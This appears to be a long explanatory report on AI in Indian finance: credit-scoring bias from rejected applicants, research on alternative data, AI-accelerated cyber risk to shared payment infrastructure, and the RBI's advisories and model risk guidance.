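Alternative data helps people who leave digital traces. Those who deal in cash, share a phone or do not understand the consent screen leave few, so a model never assesses some of them. Lenders told the RBI committee that AI could extend credit through alternative scoring and multilingual chatbots, but they also named sparse data, gaps in financial literacy and cost as obstacles.

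The hardest problem to correct is that a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Developers train each new version of the model only on approved loans. That data includes the losses from bad borrowers but nothing about good borrowers who were rejected, so the new version has no evidence that the earlier rejections were wrong.

Lenders can partly remedy this. They can ask a credit bureau whether the people they refused later repaid another lender, though the bureau will have no such record for people whom every lender refused. They can also approve a small random sample of the applicants their model would reject, and see whether they repay. This costs money, and a bank manager may find it awkward to explain why the bank lent to people its own model had marked as bad risks.

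### A worked example

In this invented example, two groups, A and B, each send a lender 1,000 applications. The groups are equally creditworthy: in each, 900 people would repay and 100 would default. The lender's model rejects 80 of the 100 who would default in each group. But it identifies good borrowers more accurately in group A, wrongly rejecting 5% of them compared with 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B with cash-flow data |
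|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 855 | 630 | 765 |
| Good borrowers rejected | 45 | 270 | 135 |
| Bad borrowers approved | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bad borrowers rejected | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 87.5% | 65% | 78.5% |
| Defaults among approved loans | 2.3% | 3.1% | 2.5% |

The lender has been too strict with group B. Of the 350 people it rejected in that group, 270 (77%) would have repaid, compared with 36% of those it rejected in group A. But the lender sees only the approved loans. Their default rates, 2.3% in group A and 3.1% in group B, both look sound, and if anything the gap suggests that the lender has been too generous to group B. B's rate is higher only because each group has 20 bad loans and B has fewer good ones.

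A manager who reacted to the 3.1% by tightening the rules for group B would therefore make matters worse. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either. The model makes the right decision for 93.5% of group A and 71% of group B. If B made up only 5% of applicants, the model would still look good, with an overall accuracy of 92.4%.

Suppose that cash-flow data halves the error in group B to 15%. The lender approves 135 more good borrowers and no more bad ones, and B's default rate falls to about 2.5%. At the earlier example's profit of ₹5,000 per repaid loan, the lender earns ₹675,000 more. In this case the fairer outcome is also more profitable, but the lender misses it because it cannot tell that it rejected 270 good borrowers.

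The lender could find out by lending to a random tenth of the group B applicants it would otherwise reject. On average, 27 of these 35 people would repay and eight would default, at a net cost of ₹225,000. That is a third of the gain from halving the error, although the lender would not know this beforehand. It would also learn from the 35 loans only that something was wrong, not how to fix it.

The example assumes that the groups are equally creditworthy. Real groups may differ in income or job security, so a gap in approval rates alone does not prove that a model is unfair. Comparing the share of applicants in each group who would have repaid but were rejected would be more informative, but the lender's records don't contain those figures.

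### What studies have found

*Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2020), the best-known Indian study, used a large fintech lender's records to test whether data from applicants' phones could replace a bureau score. The data, which included the number and type of apps installed and patterns in the call logs, predicted default better than the bureau score did. In a simulation of lending to people with no score, the lender could approve more of them without a rise in defaults. The benefit was likely to be greatest for people with low incomes and little education, and in areas with few banks.

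This result supports Nageswaran's hope, but credit expanded only in a simulation. The applicants had all downloaded a lending app, so they already belonged to the more digital part of the population, and the model was still trained on defaults among people the lender had approved.

*On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020), a German study, examined about 270,000 purchases at an online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery, which amounts to a short loan. It tested simple traces that any website collects, such as the type of device, the email provider and the time of day. A model using only these traces had an AUC of 69.6%, slightly better than the bureau score's 68.3%. Together they reached 73.6%, so the traces contained information that the bureau did not have. The traces worked about as well for customers without a bureau score, the German equivalent of thin-file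 borrowers. But one of the useful traces was whether the customer had an Apple or an Android device, which seems to help predict repayment partly because richer people buy Apple. Using device type as a stand-in for wealth can harm customers who are poor but reliable.

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) gives more support to the fear. The researchers predicted default on millions of US mortgages with a traditional model and a machine-learning model, using the same kind of information for both. The machine-learning model was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to see their predicted risk fall. In a simulated market where lenders used the new model to set interest rates, rates differed more both between groups and within them. The researchers attribute most of this to the model's greater flexibility in fitting complicated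 patterns, and a smaller part to its inferring borrowers' race from other inputs, so a ban on stand-ins for race would have removed only a little of the effect.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, offer an explanation for why a better model would widen a gap, and it also fits group B. They found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their credit files contain less information and much less because of how the scoring model is designed. They estimated that making the scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the disadvantaged groups' gap in mortgage approvals.

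The four studies support both the hope that AI will widen access to credit and the fear that it will leave people out, and they make it fairly clear when to expect each. Lenders tend to reach more people when they gain new information about those they could not previously assess, while a more sophisticated model applied to the old information mostly helps people who already have a long credit history. Indian lenders are buying both new information and better models, often in the same product, so a bank's report of "better credit assessment" does not show which borrowers it assesses better.

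The second effect may be stronger in business lending. Murmu said that the share of new loans going to first-time business borrowers fell from 52% in 2022–23 to 42% in 2025–26, even though lenders had better data and tools than ever. (In the speech he describes this as the share of new businesses that got credit, but his footnote makes clear that it is the share of loans.) He suspects that technology is improving service to customers whom banks already understand faster than it is reaching anyone else. The figures are weak evidence for this. The number of first-time borrowers would still have risen if total new lending grew by more than about 24% over the three years, and banks may have turned to existing customers for reasons unrelated to AI.

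The Indian study is also partly out of date, because some of its predictive power came from call logs. In 2022 the RBI told lending apps not to access borrowers' call logs and contact lists, for good privacy reasons. Lenders now have to get a similar benefit from data that customers agree to share, such as bank statements and tax filings. These are more obviously relevant to whether someone can repay a loan, but they contain the least information about people who are paid in cash.

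## How could an AI-driven attack or failure spread, and how is India preparing?

A cyberattack or software failure can reach many firms at once, because banks run much of the same software, hire the same suppliers and pay each other over the same networks. A faulty credit model, by contrast, mainly harms the customers of the lender that uses it.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes the effect of the most advanced AI models on cyber risk as the most immediate concern. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, warned of the risks from these models in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). Seers, who covered the letter for Reuters, writes that Bailey thinks many countries have no system for managing the release of such models.

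Indian firms share this worry. In a survey for the RBI's June 2026 Financial Stability Report, a regular review of threats to the financial system, they ranked AI-enabled attacks as the most important near-term challenge, according to Outlook Business' *AI-enabled cyber attacks emerge as most important near-term challenge*. ThreatCluster's *AI Cyber Attacks Identified as Major Threat to Indian Banking System* (2026) reports that 98% of the 43 institutions surveyed rated their own cyber risk as low to moderate. Each firm may be right about its own defences, but a bank can see little of its suppliers' defences, and the same firms ranked third-party risk second. Because the survey measures opinion, it is better evidence that firms are concerned than that attacks are occurring.

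In a hypothetical example, five banks send instant payments through a platform run by one company. When a customer pays someone, the bank's app passes the instruction to the platform, which checks it for fraud and forwards it to the recipient's bank. The platform contains standard software components that the banks also use, and it runs on computers rented from a cloud provider.

### Flaws in shared software

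Programmers build most software partly from ready-made components, so a flaw in a popular component affects thousands of products. Once the component's developers learn of the flaw, they publish a repair, or patch, which each bank has to test and install. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, then target firms that have not installed it. If attackers find the flaw before the developers do, it is called a zero-day vulnerability, and banks have no patch to install.

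AI speeds up finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, but a bank still has to check that a patch will not break its payment system, and may have to wait for a quiet night to install it. Suppose five banks need 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 days to install a patch. If attackers need 45 days to turn the flaw into a working attack, all five banks will have installed the patch in time. If AI cuts this to three days, four of them are exposed.

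The attackers need to breach only one of the four banks. From there, they could send the platform payment instructions that look genuine, and the platform would pass them on to the other banks. If the platform has the same flaw, they can attack it directly. The banks would then notice unexplained transfers. Unable to tell genuine instructions from fake ones, they would probably disconnect from the platform, and wages and supplier payments would stop. Some customers would rush to withdraw cash. A bank relying on incoming payments to cover its outgoing ones could run short of money that day, even if it was otherwise sound and its own systems had not been breached.

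Parts of this chain have already happened. The RBI's first assessment was that Claude Mythos could speed up the discovery of flaws, according to NDTV's *RBI In Talks With Banks To Assess Risks Posed By Anthropic's Mythos*. The model had found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, according to the newsletter All About Fintech (2026). On 22 October, *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026) reported that security agencies were urging organisations to update their systems immediately or take them offline. In November, CERT-In and its US counterpart issued urgent warnings about a critical flaw in OpenJDK, a free version of the Java software that many businesses use, according to Business Standard's *AI errors could pose cascading risks to financial institutions* (2026). These warnings show that a single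 flaw can affect many organisations, but they are not evidence that anyone used AI to attack a bank.

Rushed repairs can also cause outages. In the same week, Business Standard linked technology outages in the United States to a rush to fix flaws that AI had detected. A bank that skips tests to install a patch within a day may bring down its own payments. If all five banks install the same bad patch on the same day, the disruption could look much like an attack.

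In India's clearest recent case, the attack began at the links between firms. Banks connect to non-bank lenders and fintech firms through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one company's software send instructions to another's. Hackers had compromised the API that two non-bank lenders in Mumbai used to tell ICICI Bank to pay out loans. On 8 and 9 October 2026, the lenders lost about $2 million in more than 700 unauthorised instant transfers from their ICICI accounts, according to a police complaint described in VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026). The transfers averaged less than $3,000, an ordinary size for a small loan, which may be why the thieves could make so many.

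CERT-In warned on 9 October that hackers were stealing API credentials to move lenders' money, "possibly" with AI-assisted tools. Six weeks later Sanjay Lohiya, the finance ministry's top official for financial services, said it was still not entirely clear how far AI was involved in attacks, according to Business Standard's *DFS Secy urges banks, NBFCs to collaborate on cyber security* (2026). The theft is therefore good evidence that criminals can reach a bank's payment system through a smaller partner, but weak evidence of AI's role. The reported loss fell on just two lenders, and an attack that spreads between firms until it disrupts the whole system remains a projection.

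### Dependence on the same few providers

Payments at all five banks would also stop if the platform failed for any other reason, such as a fire, a bad update or an outage at its cloud provider. The banks could not quickly switch to a competitor, because they would first have to sign a contract, connect their systems and test them.

Joining the shared platform may still be a good choice for each bank. Suppose a bank's own payment system fails on 1% of days and the shared platform on 0.1%. Joining then cuts each bank's outages by 90%. But if the five banks had separate systems that failed independently, the chance of all five being down on a given day would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. With the shared platform, it is one in a thousand, or about once every three years. Sharing therefore makes a simultaneous outage far more likely, and no single bank bears all the losses from one.

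India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) handles about 30 million payments an hour on average, so even a short outage would affect people across the country.

Before Mythos, the RBI's June 2025 stability report had already warned that over-reliance on a few large IT and cloud companies had created concentration risk, according to LatestLY's *Adopt risk-based supervision, zero-trust approach to curb cyberfrauds*. The 2026 survey found that banks also rely heavily on outside vendors for cybersecurity itself, Outlook Money reports. A flaw at a popular security vendor would therefore weaken many banks' defences at once. Bailey's letter raised the same concern about the global financial system, warning that AI-driven cyber risk could undermine confidence "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds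 the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

India has already had a failure much like the one in the example, and it did not require advanced AI. In July 2024, attackers used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against C-Edge Technologies, a supplier of banking systems to small lenders. NPCI, which operates UPI, cut the company off from the retail payment network to protect everyone else. This kept the attack from reaching the larger banks, but customers of about 300 small banks temporarily lost access to the network because of a single weak supplier.

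These links are hard to see in the usual measures of financial risk. The Reserve Bank of India's June 2026 report includes an analysis of contagion, which estimates the losses if a bank fails and cannot pay what it owes. But two banks that have never lent to each other can still stop working at the same time because they use the same technology supplier.

AI adds another layer of suppliers. Malhotra listed reliance on a limited group of models and vendors among seven areas of AI risk, Retail Banker International reports. Suppose the platform's fraud check depends on a model that an AI company runs on its own computers. If the model goes offline, the platform can let payments through unchecked or stop them all. A faulty update might be worse, because it could let bad payments through unnoticed at all five banks for days.

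For now, dependence on AI models is probably a smaller danger in India than dependence on payment and cloud companies. When the RBI surveyed firms in 2025, an outage at a major AI company would probably have interrupted some staff chatbots but few payments. The risk will grow as lenders connect models to systems that move money. C S Setty, who chairs State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, said in November that AI errors could cascade through connected systems, and proposed a limit on transactions among other remedies. For example, if an agent can reverse at most ₹1 million of payments before a person must approve more, it will do limited damage when it mistakes genuine payments for duplicates.

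### Models that react alike

Similar models can also cause trouble when every supplier is working normally. Suppose ten funds hold the same shares, and each fund's sale lowers the price by half a percentage point. Bad news causes a 2% fall. If all ten funds use models that sell after a 2% fall, they all sell, and the total fall is 7%. If their models instead sell at 2%, 3%, 4% and so on up to 11%, only one fund sells. The total fall is then 2.5%, which is not enough to trigger the next fund. Each model follows a sensible rule in both cases, but the fall is larger in the first because all the models sell at the same point.

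AI could make trading strategies less varied if many firms buy the same model or train their own on the same data. It could also make them more varied, because a flexible model may find strategies that older programs missed. Which effect is stronger depends on how many independent models traders use, and firms have commercial reasons to keep that secret.

The same thing can happen in payments. Suppose the shared platform goes down for two hours. When it recovers, the delayed payments all arrive at once, and a sudden burst of payments is also what many frauds look like. If the five banks had different fraud models, perhaps one would block the burst, but if they all bought the same model, all five may block it. Customers whose payments fail will try again, which makes the burst larger, so a short technical fault could become a long outage.

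This danger has the least direct evidence of the three. The FSB raised it in a 2024 report on AI, under the heading of market correlations. The best-known precedent involved simpler programs. On 6 May 2010, when the main US share indices were already falling, automated trading helped push them down a further 5% to 6% within minutes, and prices then recovered almost as quickly. The episode shows that programs can amplify one another's sales, but not that modern AI models would do so more often than the programs they replace.

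Most recent official warnings about AI and markets concern investment in AI rather than its use. The Financial Stability Board reports Bailey's concern that investors have borrowed more to buy shares while prices are high and optimism about AI is strong, which could amplify a fall. Outlook Business reports that the RBI has also described AI-led share gains as a source of fragility. This kind of crash could happen even if every trader were human, and it is closer to the "bubble" that Nageswaran mentioned in August.

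As a general safeguard against market falls, India's exchanges normally halt share trading nationwide when a main index moves by 10% in a day, with further limits at 15% and 20%. A halt gives people time to find out whether the models are reacting to real news or to each other. Payments have no equivalent safeguard because stopping them would cause the disruption it was meant to prevent.

### What the finance minister asked for

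The government's response began on 23 April 2026, when the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the heads of the banks. *Mythos impact* (Surabhi, 2026) reports that the finance ministry and the RBI were already assessing the risks from Mythos. According to NDTV, the RBI had spent about two weeks discussing the model with the US Federal Reserve.

Sitharaman described the threat as unprecedented, according to News On AIR. She told banks to secure their systems before an attack, hire the best security specialists, and report any suspicious activity immediately to CERT-In and other authorities. She also asked the Indian Banks' Association, the industry's representative body, to develop a way for banks to respond together, and advised banks and agencies to set up a system for sharing threat intelligence in real time.

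Sharing intelligence is the requested measure best suited to the danger. In the example, the bank that patches in two days may see the first signs of an attack. If it tells the others within the hour, they can block the attacker's route while they are still testing the patch. But a bank that admits to an intrusion may lose customers, and banks seem to have shared fairly little. In November, Lohiya was still urging banks, non-bank lenders and insurers to share their defence strategies and stop treating them as trade secrets, and said he had asked the association to start regular meetings between banks and technology vendors.

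### The regulators' advisories

Four days after the April meeting, the RBI sent commercial banks an advisory on "AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards". A second one, for payment companies that are not banks, followed on 1 June. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) goes through the document clause by clause. One part deals with attackers who use AI, and the other with the AI that banks use themselves. Several of the measures would interrupt the chain of events on the shared platform:

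| Measure in the RBI's advisory | Likely effect in the example |
|---|---|
| Keep an up-to-date inventory of systems and software components | Each bank can quickly find out whether it has the flawed component |
| Patch critical and exposed systems faster, and record any exceptions | Fewer banks are still exposed when the attack begins |
| Assume that an intruder is already inside, and trust no user or device by default | One stolen login opens fewer systems |
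| Treat AI agents as privileged users, with minimal access, approval gates and full logs | A faulty or hijacked agent can move less money |
| Prepare fallback and recovery arrangements for AI systems | Payments can continue when the fraud model is offline |
| Rehearse attacks and update response plans | Staff know who may disconnect the platform |

The measures KPMG lists are all sensible, and most were good practice before Mythos. Their main weakness is that each firm carries them out alone. A bank can assess its own AI vendors without knowing that four other banks depend on the same vendor. None of the measures involves a regulator adding up these dependencies across the sector, although the RBI could do so from the information it collects.

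In June, the RBI also gave banks and other regulated entities until the end of the month to compare their defences with what the new threats require, have the board approve the assessment, and submit an action plan with dates. Outlook Business' *RBI moves to shield banks from emerging AI threats* attributes this to a Business Standard report. Board approval makes it harder for directors to say later that they did not know about a weakness, but it doesn't ensure that the plan is good. All About Fintech predicted that many firms would produce documents that satisfied the RBI but contained no test results.

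Sources differ on which firms had to comply. Outlook Business and All About Fintech say the demand applied to regulated entities generally. KPMG lists only the non-bank payment companies and commercial banks, including small finance banks and payments banks. If KPMG's list is complete, the advisories did not cover non-bank lenders, the kind of firm that lost money in October.

By then the RBI had found that advice was not enough. In a series of meetings that autumn, it asked banks to prove that they were complying with existing rules and to explain how they were preparing for AI risks, three unnamed sources told Reuters in a story carried by VCCircle. It also told them to look for weaknesses in their API links. One source, a consultant to large banks, said that banks were slow to carry out the RBI's directives. Another said hackers saw smaller lenders and their vendors as "softer targets".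 The RBI has since asked both banks and non-bank lenders to strengthen API controls and improve their monitoring of transfers, according to Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026).

SEBI's main step for the markets was its May security advisory, which addresses attacks on exchanges and brokers but not trading models that react in the same way. The insurance regulator, IRDAI, set a tighter deadline than the RBI. It told insurers' security chiefs to review their defences immediately and report on their actions by 22 May, according to The Mainstream's *RBI reviews AI cyber risks with banks amid rising security concerns*.

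### The cybersecurity strategy

The government has also prepared a strategy for the whole financial sector, an idea that predates the alarm over Mythos. The Financial Stability and Development Council, which brings together India's financial regulators under the finance minister, considered it in June 2025, according to FinTech BizNews' *Enrich UX By Seamless KYC Processes* (2025). The council was responding partly to recommendations from the Financial Sector Assessment Programme, a joint review by the IMF and the World Bank.

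An inter-ministerial group that includes regulators and cybersecurity agencies then drafted the strategy. By July 2026, it had five sub-groups and planned more than 50 recommendations, according to Free Press Journal's *India Plans National Cybersecurity Strategy For Finance Sector With AI Risk Focus*. The sub-groups covered regulatory questions, third-party risks, consumer protection, dependence on other industries, and new technologies such as AI. A power or phone network failure could disrupt a bank even if its own software worked perfectly.

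The plan was to set common standards for reporting incidents, minimum requirements for resilience, and rules for managing shared infrastructure. The newspaper gives the example of an attack on a payment platform that several banks use, where overlapping responsibilities could delay the response. In the five-bank example, the platform might report to the RBI and CERT-In, while each bank reports separately and has only part of the picture. Someone has to decide whether to shut the platform down, which would stop millions of legitimate payments if done too early but give the thieves more time if delayed. Settling in advance who makes this decision, and on what evidence, would help a great deal.

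On 23 October 2026, the council "took note" of the finished strategy, according to Business Standard's *FSDC flags AI boom, rising global bond yields as financial stability risks* (2026). Nageswaran attended the meeting. In its statement, the finance ministry mentioned putting the strategy into effect but gave no dates. The government does not appear to have published the text, so it is unclear how many of the roughly 50 recommendations the final version includes, or whether any will bind banks and their suppliers.

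IANS's *FSDC reviews India's macro-financial stability amid rising global uncertainties* (2026) reports that the council also discussed the defences of regional rural banks, which lend mainly in the countryside. This was a good choice, given what happened to small banks in 2024. IANS's *India advances efforts to secure financial infrastructure against cyber threats* (2026) summarises an India Narrative report which argues that a poorly defended rural co-operative could let hackers into the national network. According to the same report, in October the RBI opened a data centre and a cybersecurity training institute in Bhubaneswar, far from its existing hubs, and the government decided to create an independent pool of technical defenders.

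### Access to advanced models

Banks could use models such as Mythos to find their own flaws before attackers do. By early June 2026, Anthropic had extended Mythos access to selected companies and financial institutions in more than 15 additional countries, including India, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*. Details of the participants were still to come, so it was unclear whether they included any Indian bank. Swaminathan, the RBI deputy governor, said the central bank would decide with the government and other regulators how to use the access "once this opportunity opens up".

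All About Fintech wrote that month that three Indian payment firms, Paytm, Razorpay and Pine Labs, had asked for access and that most applicants were still waiting. It also wrote that the software companies Infosys and TCS were using an earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to test their systems, including Finacle, which many Indian institutions use to run their accounts. The newsletter does not name its sources, so these details are uncertain. Testing Finacle at Infosys, which makes it, would be an efficient way to use a scarce model, because a single repair would benefit every bank that installs the update, including small ones that could not have found the flaw themselves.

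A bank that gives an AI model its code and network plans also reveals them to the company that runs the model, unless the contract and the technical set-up prevent this. Outlook Business reports that Indian firms were weighing this risk, along with rules that require some data to stay in India.

### The shortage of security staff

A model can produce a long list of flaws, but people have to decide which to repair first and check that the repairs work. In November 2026, Business Standard reported that India had too few experienced chief information security officers, the executives responsible for protecting a firm's systems and data. RBI inspectors had begun to ask firms during routine audits whether they had one. A senior banker said that India lacked enough talent to serve its hundreds of banks and non-bank lenders.

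Smaller firms are likely to suffer most from a shortage of security staff, because they cannot match the salaries or careers that a large bank offers. State Bank of India was advertising six senior posts in AI, data and governance at the time, the best paid at up to ₹16 million a year. These posts are only indirect evidence of the shortage because they are not security jobs, but they give an idea of the pay a small lender has to compete with.

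The evidence from India consists mainly of remarks by a few unnamed executives, and nobody has published a count of vacancies. The remarks are consistent with an international survey by Fortinet, a security company, in which 66% of Asia-Pacific respondents found it hard to recruit security staff with AI experience. Fortinet sells products to firms that are short of staff, so its figures call for some caution.

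The shortage makes Sitharaman's instruction to hire the best specialists hard for the whole sector to follow. If State Bank of India strengthens its defences by recruiting a small lender's security chief, the small lender becomes more vulnerable and attackers may target it instead. Training more specialists will take years. Sharing warnings and tested repairs, as Lohiya proposes, is quicker and would help small firms most, though each still needs someone who can act on a warning the same day.

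## What does the Reserve Bank ask of a lender that uses AI?

The RBI's advisories on cyber threats deal mainly with attackers. It has separate guidance on model risk, which is the risk of harm from a lender's model that is wrong, out of date or misused by staff. The RBI issued this guidance on 3 December 2026, after two drafts and a committee report. In it, the RBI asks a lender to know which models it has, to check each one as strictly as its importance deserves, and to answer for the results even if another company built the model.

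### From credit models to all models

In August 2024 the RBI proposed updating the chapter on credit risk models in its October 2002 guidance note with a draft circular, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (RBI, 2024). The draft covered models that lenders use to choose borrowers, score them, set prices and manage risk. It was addressed to banks, co-operative banks, non-bank lenders and the state development institutions. It did not cover models used outside lending, such as those that answer customers' questions.

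The FREE-AI report followed on 13 August 2025. The committee behind it, which the computer scientist Pushpak Bhattacharyya chaired, looked at AI in all parts of finance and set out seven principles, which it called "sutras":

- Trust is the foundation: finance depends on public confidence, which AI must not weaken.
- People first: AI should support human decisions, and people should have the final say.
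- Innovation over restraint: if other things are equal, regulators should prefer responsible innovation to caution.
- Fairness and equity: AI should not discriminate, and should widen access where it can.
- Accountability: the firm that deploys an AI system answers for what it does.
- Understandable by design: developers should build in explanations from the start.
- Safety, resilience and sustainability: systems should withstand shocks and attacks, and use energy sparingly.

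The committee grouped its 26 recommendations under six pillars. Infrastructure, policy and capacity are meant to help firms adopt AI, while governance, protection and assurance are meant to limit the harm. The six recommendations that matter most to a lender include a board-approved policy on AI, an inventory of the firm's AI systems that is updated at least every six months, and "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave.

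The other three recommendations concern regulators as well as lenders. The committee proposed a sector-wide register of AI systems, so regulators could see how many firms depend on the same supplier. It proposed that firms report AI incidents to regulators, who would treat honest reports leniently. It also suggested that supervisors be lenient about a firm's first AI error if the firm had followed proper safeguards, although the firm would still have to compensate customers.

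Ten months later, on 24 June 2026, the RBI published the draft model risk guidance. In its press release, the RBI (2026) presented the draft as the successor to both earlier documents and said that firms were now using models in many kinds of decision. The draft therefore applied to every model a regulated entity uses. It also named credit information companies and companies that buy bad loans, neither of which the 2024 circular had addressed. Adding credit information companies was sensible because many lenders use the same bureau score, and a fault in it could affect all of them.

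The draft contains clear counterparts to the recommended board policy, inventory and red-teaming, all of which give lenders work. It has no sector-wide register, no duty to report AI incidents to the RBI and no promise of leniency. These three measures would have given regulators work, and the RBI may have left them out only because guidance addressed to lenders is the wrong place for them. Omitting the register is still a real loss, because it is the only one of the six measures the RBI could use to see how many lenders a single faulty model would affect.

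### What changed in December

The public had until 24 July to comment on the draft, and the RBI issued the guidance a little over four months later. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) describes guidance that matches the June draft on every point the article covers. It applies to the same eleven kinds of firm. It still holds firms responsible for the models they buy, and still requires independent validation, a board committee's approval of high-risk models and a yearly review of risk tiers. It replaces the 2002 chapter, as proposed in the draft. The RBI repeated that further requirements for AI may follow, but gave no timetable.

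The main structure therefore seems to have survived the consultation. EconoTimes does not mention explainability, bias tests, automatic updates or notices to customers, so the June draft is the best guide to what the RBI wants on these points, though the wording may have changed.

### What counts as a model

The RBI's draft defines a model as a system that takes in data and assumptions, processes them with a statistical, mathematical or similar technique, and produces a result that the firm uses in its business. The definition includes simple decision rules if they materially affect decisions, and it applies whether or not the firm considers the tool a model.

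The draft illustrates this with a loan-pricing spreadsheet. On its own, the spreadsheet may be only a calculator. It becomes a model when the lender enters the borrower type, loan length, credit score and collateral value, applies its interest-rate grid, and charges the resulting rate.

Even a spreadsheet that only adds numbers can do enough damage to justify this. Suppose a lender charges a base rate of 10%, plus three percentage points for a low credit score and one for a loan without collateral. An employee accidentally deletes the one-point charge, and nobody notices until the lender has made 5,000 unsecured loans of ₹200,000 each. The lender has underpriced ₹1 billion of lending and loses about ₹10 million a year.

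Defining a model by its use also avoids most arguments about what counts as AI, a question that complicated the RBI's 2025 survey. But it means a large bank, which may have thousands of spreadsheets, must decide which of them materially affect a decision.

The draft sets extra requirements for AI and machine learning but defines neither term. A lender could try to avoid these requirements by claiming that its logistic regression is ordinary statistics, even though its developers would call the same model machine learning in other contexts. The general requirements would still apply, but the lender might skip the fairness assessment, which is as necessary for a regression as for a newer method.

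### Who is responsible inside the firm

Malhotra told bankers in August that the bank, not the algorithm, is ultimately accountable for a decision, as Raj (2026) reports in *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*. The RBI's draft applies the same principle to every regulated entity and divides the work within the firm.

The board approves a framework for managing models and decides how much model risk the firm will accept. Its risk management committee reads the validation reports on high-risk models and decides whether the firm may use those models. The committee also oversees AI models, models from outside providers, and any model the firm has approved as an exception to its own standards. Senior managers supply the staff and keep the records.

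Below them are three "lines of defence". The model's owner, usually the business unit that wants to use it, must make sure the model suits its purpose. A separate team validates it. Internal audit then checks that both have done their jobs. The separation matters because a lending manager with a sales target has a reason to favour a model that approves more loans.

A lender must record every model in an inventory before relying on it. Each entry lists the model's owner, developer, validator and approver, its intended use and risk tier, and the other models that supply its data or depend on its output. If a lender finds that its income estimator has been wrong since March, the inventory should show at once that the credit score and the pricing tool were affected too.

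The Reserve Bank asks lenders to keep retired models, with their documentation, in their inventory for at least ten years. A borrower may dispute a home loan years after the lender has replaced the model used to price it.

### Risk tiers

A lender cannot check every model equally strictly, so it assigns each one a risk tier. The tier determines how often and how thoroughly the lender validates the model, how closely the lender monitors it, and who has to approve it. The RBI tells firms to consider mainly the model's complexity and its materiality, meaning its importance to the business and its customers. For AI models, firms should also consider how much they rely on the output and how much the model decides by itself. The draft does not prescribe a formula or a number of tiers.

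It does rule out one tempting formula. A firm must not let one factor cancel another, and the RBI's example is a simple but very important model whose simplicity pulls its tier down too far. An average does exactly this. In the following invented example, a lender scores importance and complexity from 1 to 5 and treats a result of 4 or more as high risk:

| Tool | Importance | Complexity | Average | Higher of average and importance |
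|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-pricing spreadsheet | 5 | 1 | 3 (medium) | 5 (high) |
| Loan-scoring model | 5 | 4 | 4.5 (high) | 5 (high) |
| AI tool that sorts staff emails | 1 | 5 | 3 (medium) | 3 (medium) |

Averaging the complexity and importance scores puts the spreadsheet that prices every loan in the same tier as the tool that sorts emails. Complexity affects how likely a mistake is and how hard it is to find, while importance determines how much harm the mistake does. A simple model may fail less often than a complex one used for the same job, but its failures do just as much harm. Using the importance score as a minimum, as in the last column, keeps the spreadsheet in a higher tier than the email tool.

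The RBI's principle also applies in reverse, so low importance should not entirely cancel high complexity. But asking directors to approve an email sorter would waste their time, and the word "disproportionate" in the draft leaves firms some room for judgement, which they may also abuse. Models in the medium tier do not need the board committee's approval, so managers in a business unit will tend to rate their own models as being of medium importance.

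### The additional requirements for AI

In its draft, the RBI asks each firm to set a threshold for explainability, which the draft defines as a model's ability to show the important factors behind its results in an understandable way. The threshold should be higher for models that make important decisions or greatly affect customers.

A logistic regression meets a high threshold easily, because each input adds a known amount to the total. For a more flexible model, developers often use Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the result among the inputs. Suppose the average applicant has a predicted default risk of 5%. Knowing only that an applicant's income is low raises the estimate to 8%, knowing only that the deposits are irregular raises it to 7%, and knowing both raises it to 14%. Low income therefore adds three percentage points if the method considers it first and seven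 if second, an average of five. Irregular deposits add two points if considered first and six if second, an average of four. The two averages add up to nine points, the whole difference between 5% and 14%.

This shows a loan officer which inputs affected the estimate, but not whether they should have. If irregular deposits are normal in the applicant's trade, the explanation accurately explains a bad estimate. It may still help, because the officer can see what to question. The draft does not require the lender to give the applicant the explanation.

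The RBI allows models that can't meet the threshold, but expects the lender to compensate with more testing, more frequent validation, checks on the output before anyone uses it, or limits on what the model may do. This is a reasonable compromise, because a ban would have excluded most generative AI, even where a wrong answer does little harm.

Generative models also make things up, which is known as hallucination. A lender's chatbot might tell a borrower that she can skip two instalments without a charge when her contract doesn't allow it. The draft calls for "control boundaries" to prevent such errors. For example, the lender could limit the chatbot to quoting charges from the borrower's loan record and have it pass every other question about money to an employee. Firms should also check that similar inputs give similar results. A language model is not fit to supply a credit score if it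 reads the same bank statement twice and reports a monthly income of ₹30,000 the first time and ₹42,000 the second.

The draft tells firms to identify where a model might treat some groups of customers unfairly, assess its fairness, and recalibrate or redesign it if necessary. For complex models, it suggests using fewer inputs or limiting the complexity. Developers limit complexity by "regularisation", which means training the model to minimise its errors plus a penalty that grows with its complexity. The model then learns a complicated pattern only if the pattern improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

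The US mortgage research by Fuster and colleagues gives some support for limiting model complexity, since it attributed most of the unequal effects of machine learning to the models' flexibility. But a simpler model doesn't help borrowers with little credit history. The draft also doesn't specify which groups to compare or how to measure fairness. One lender could compare approval rates between men and women, another could compare error rates between regions, and both could report that they had assessed fairness.

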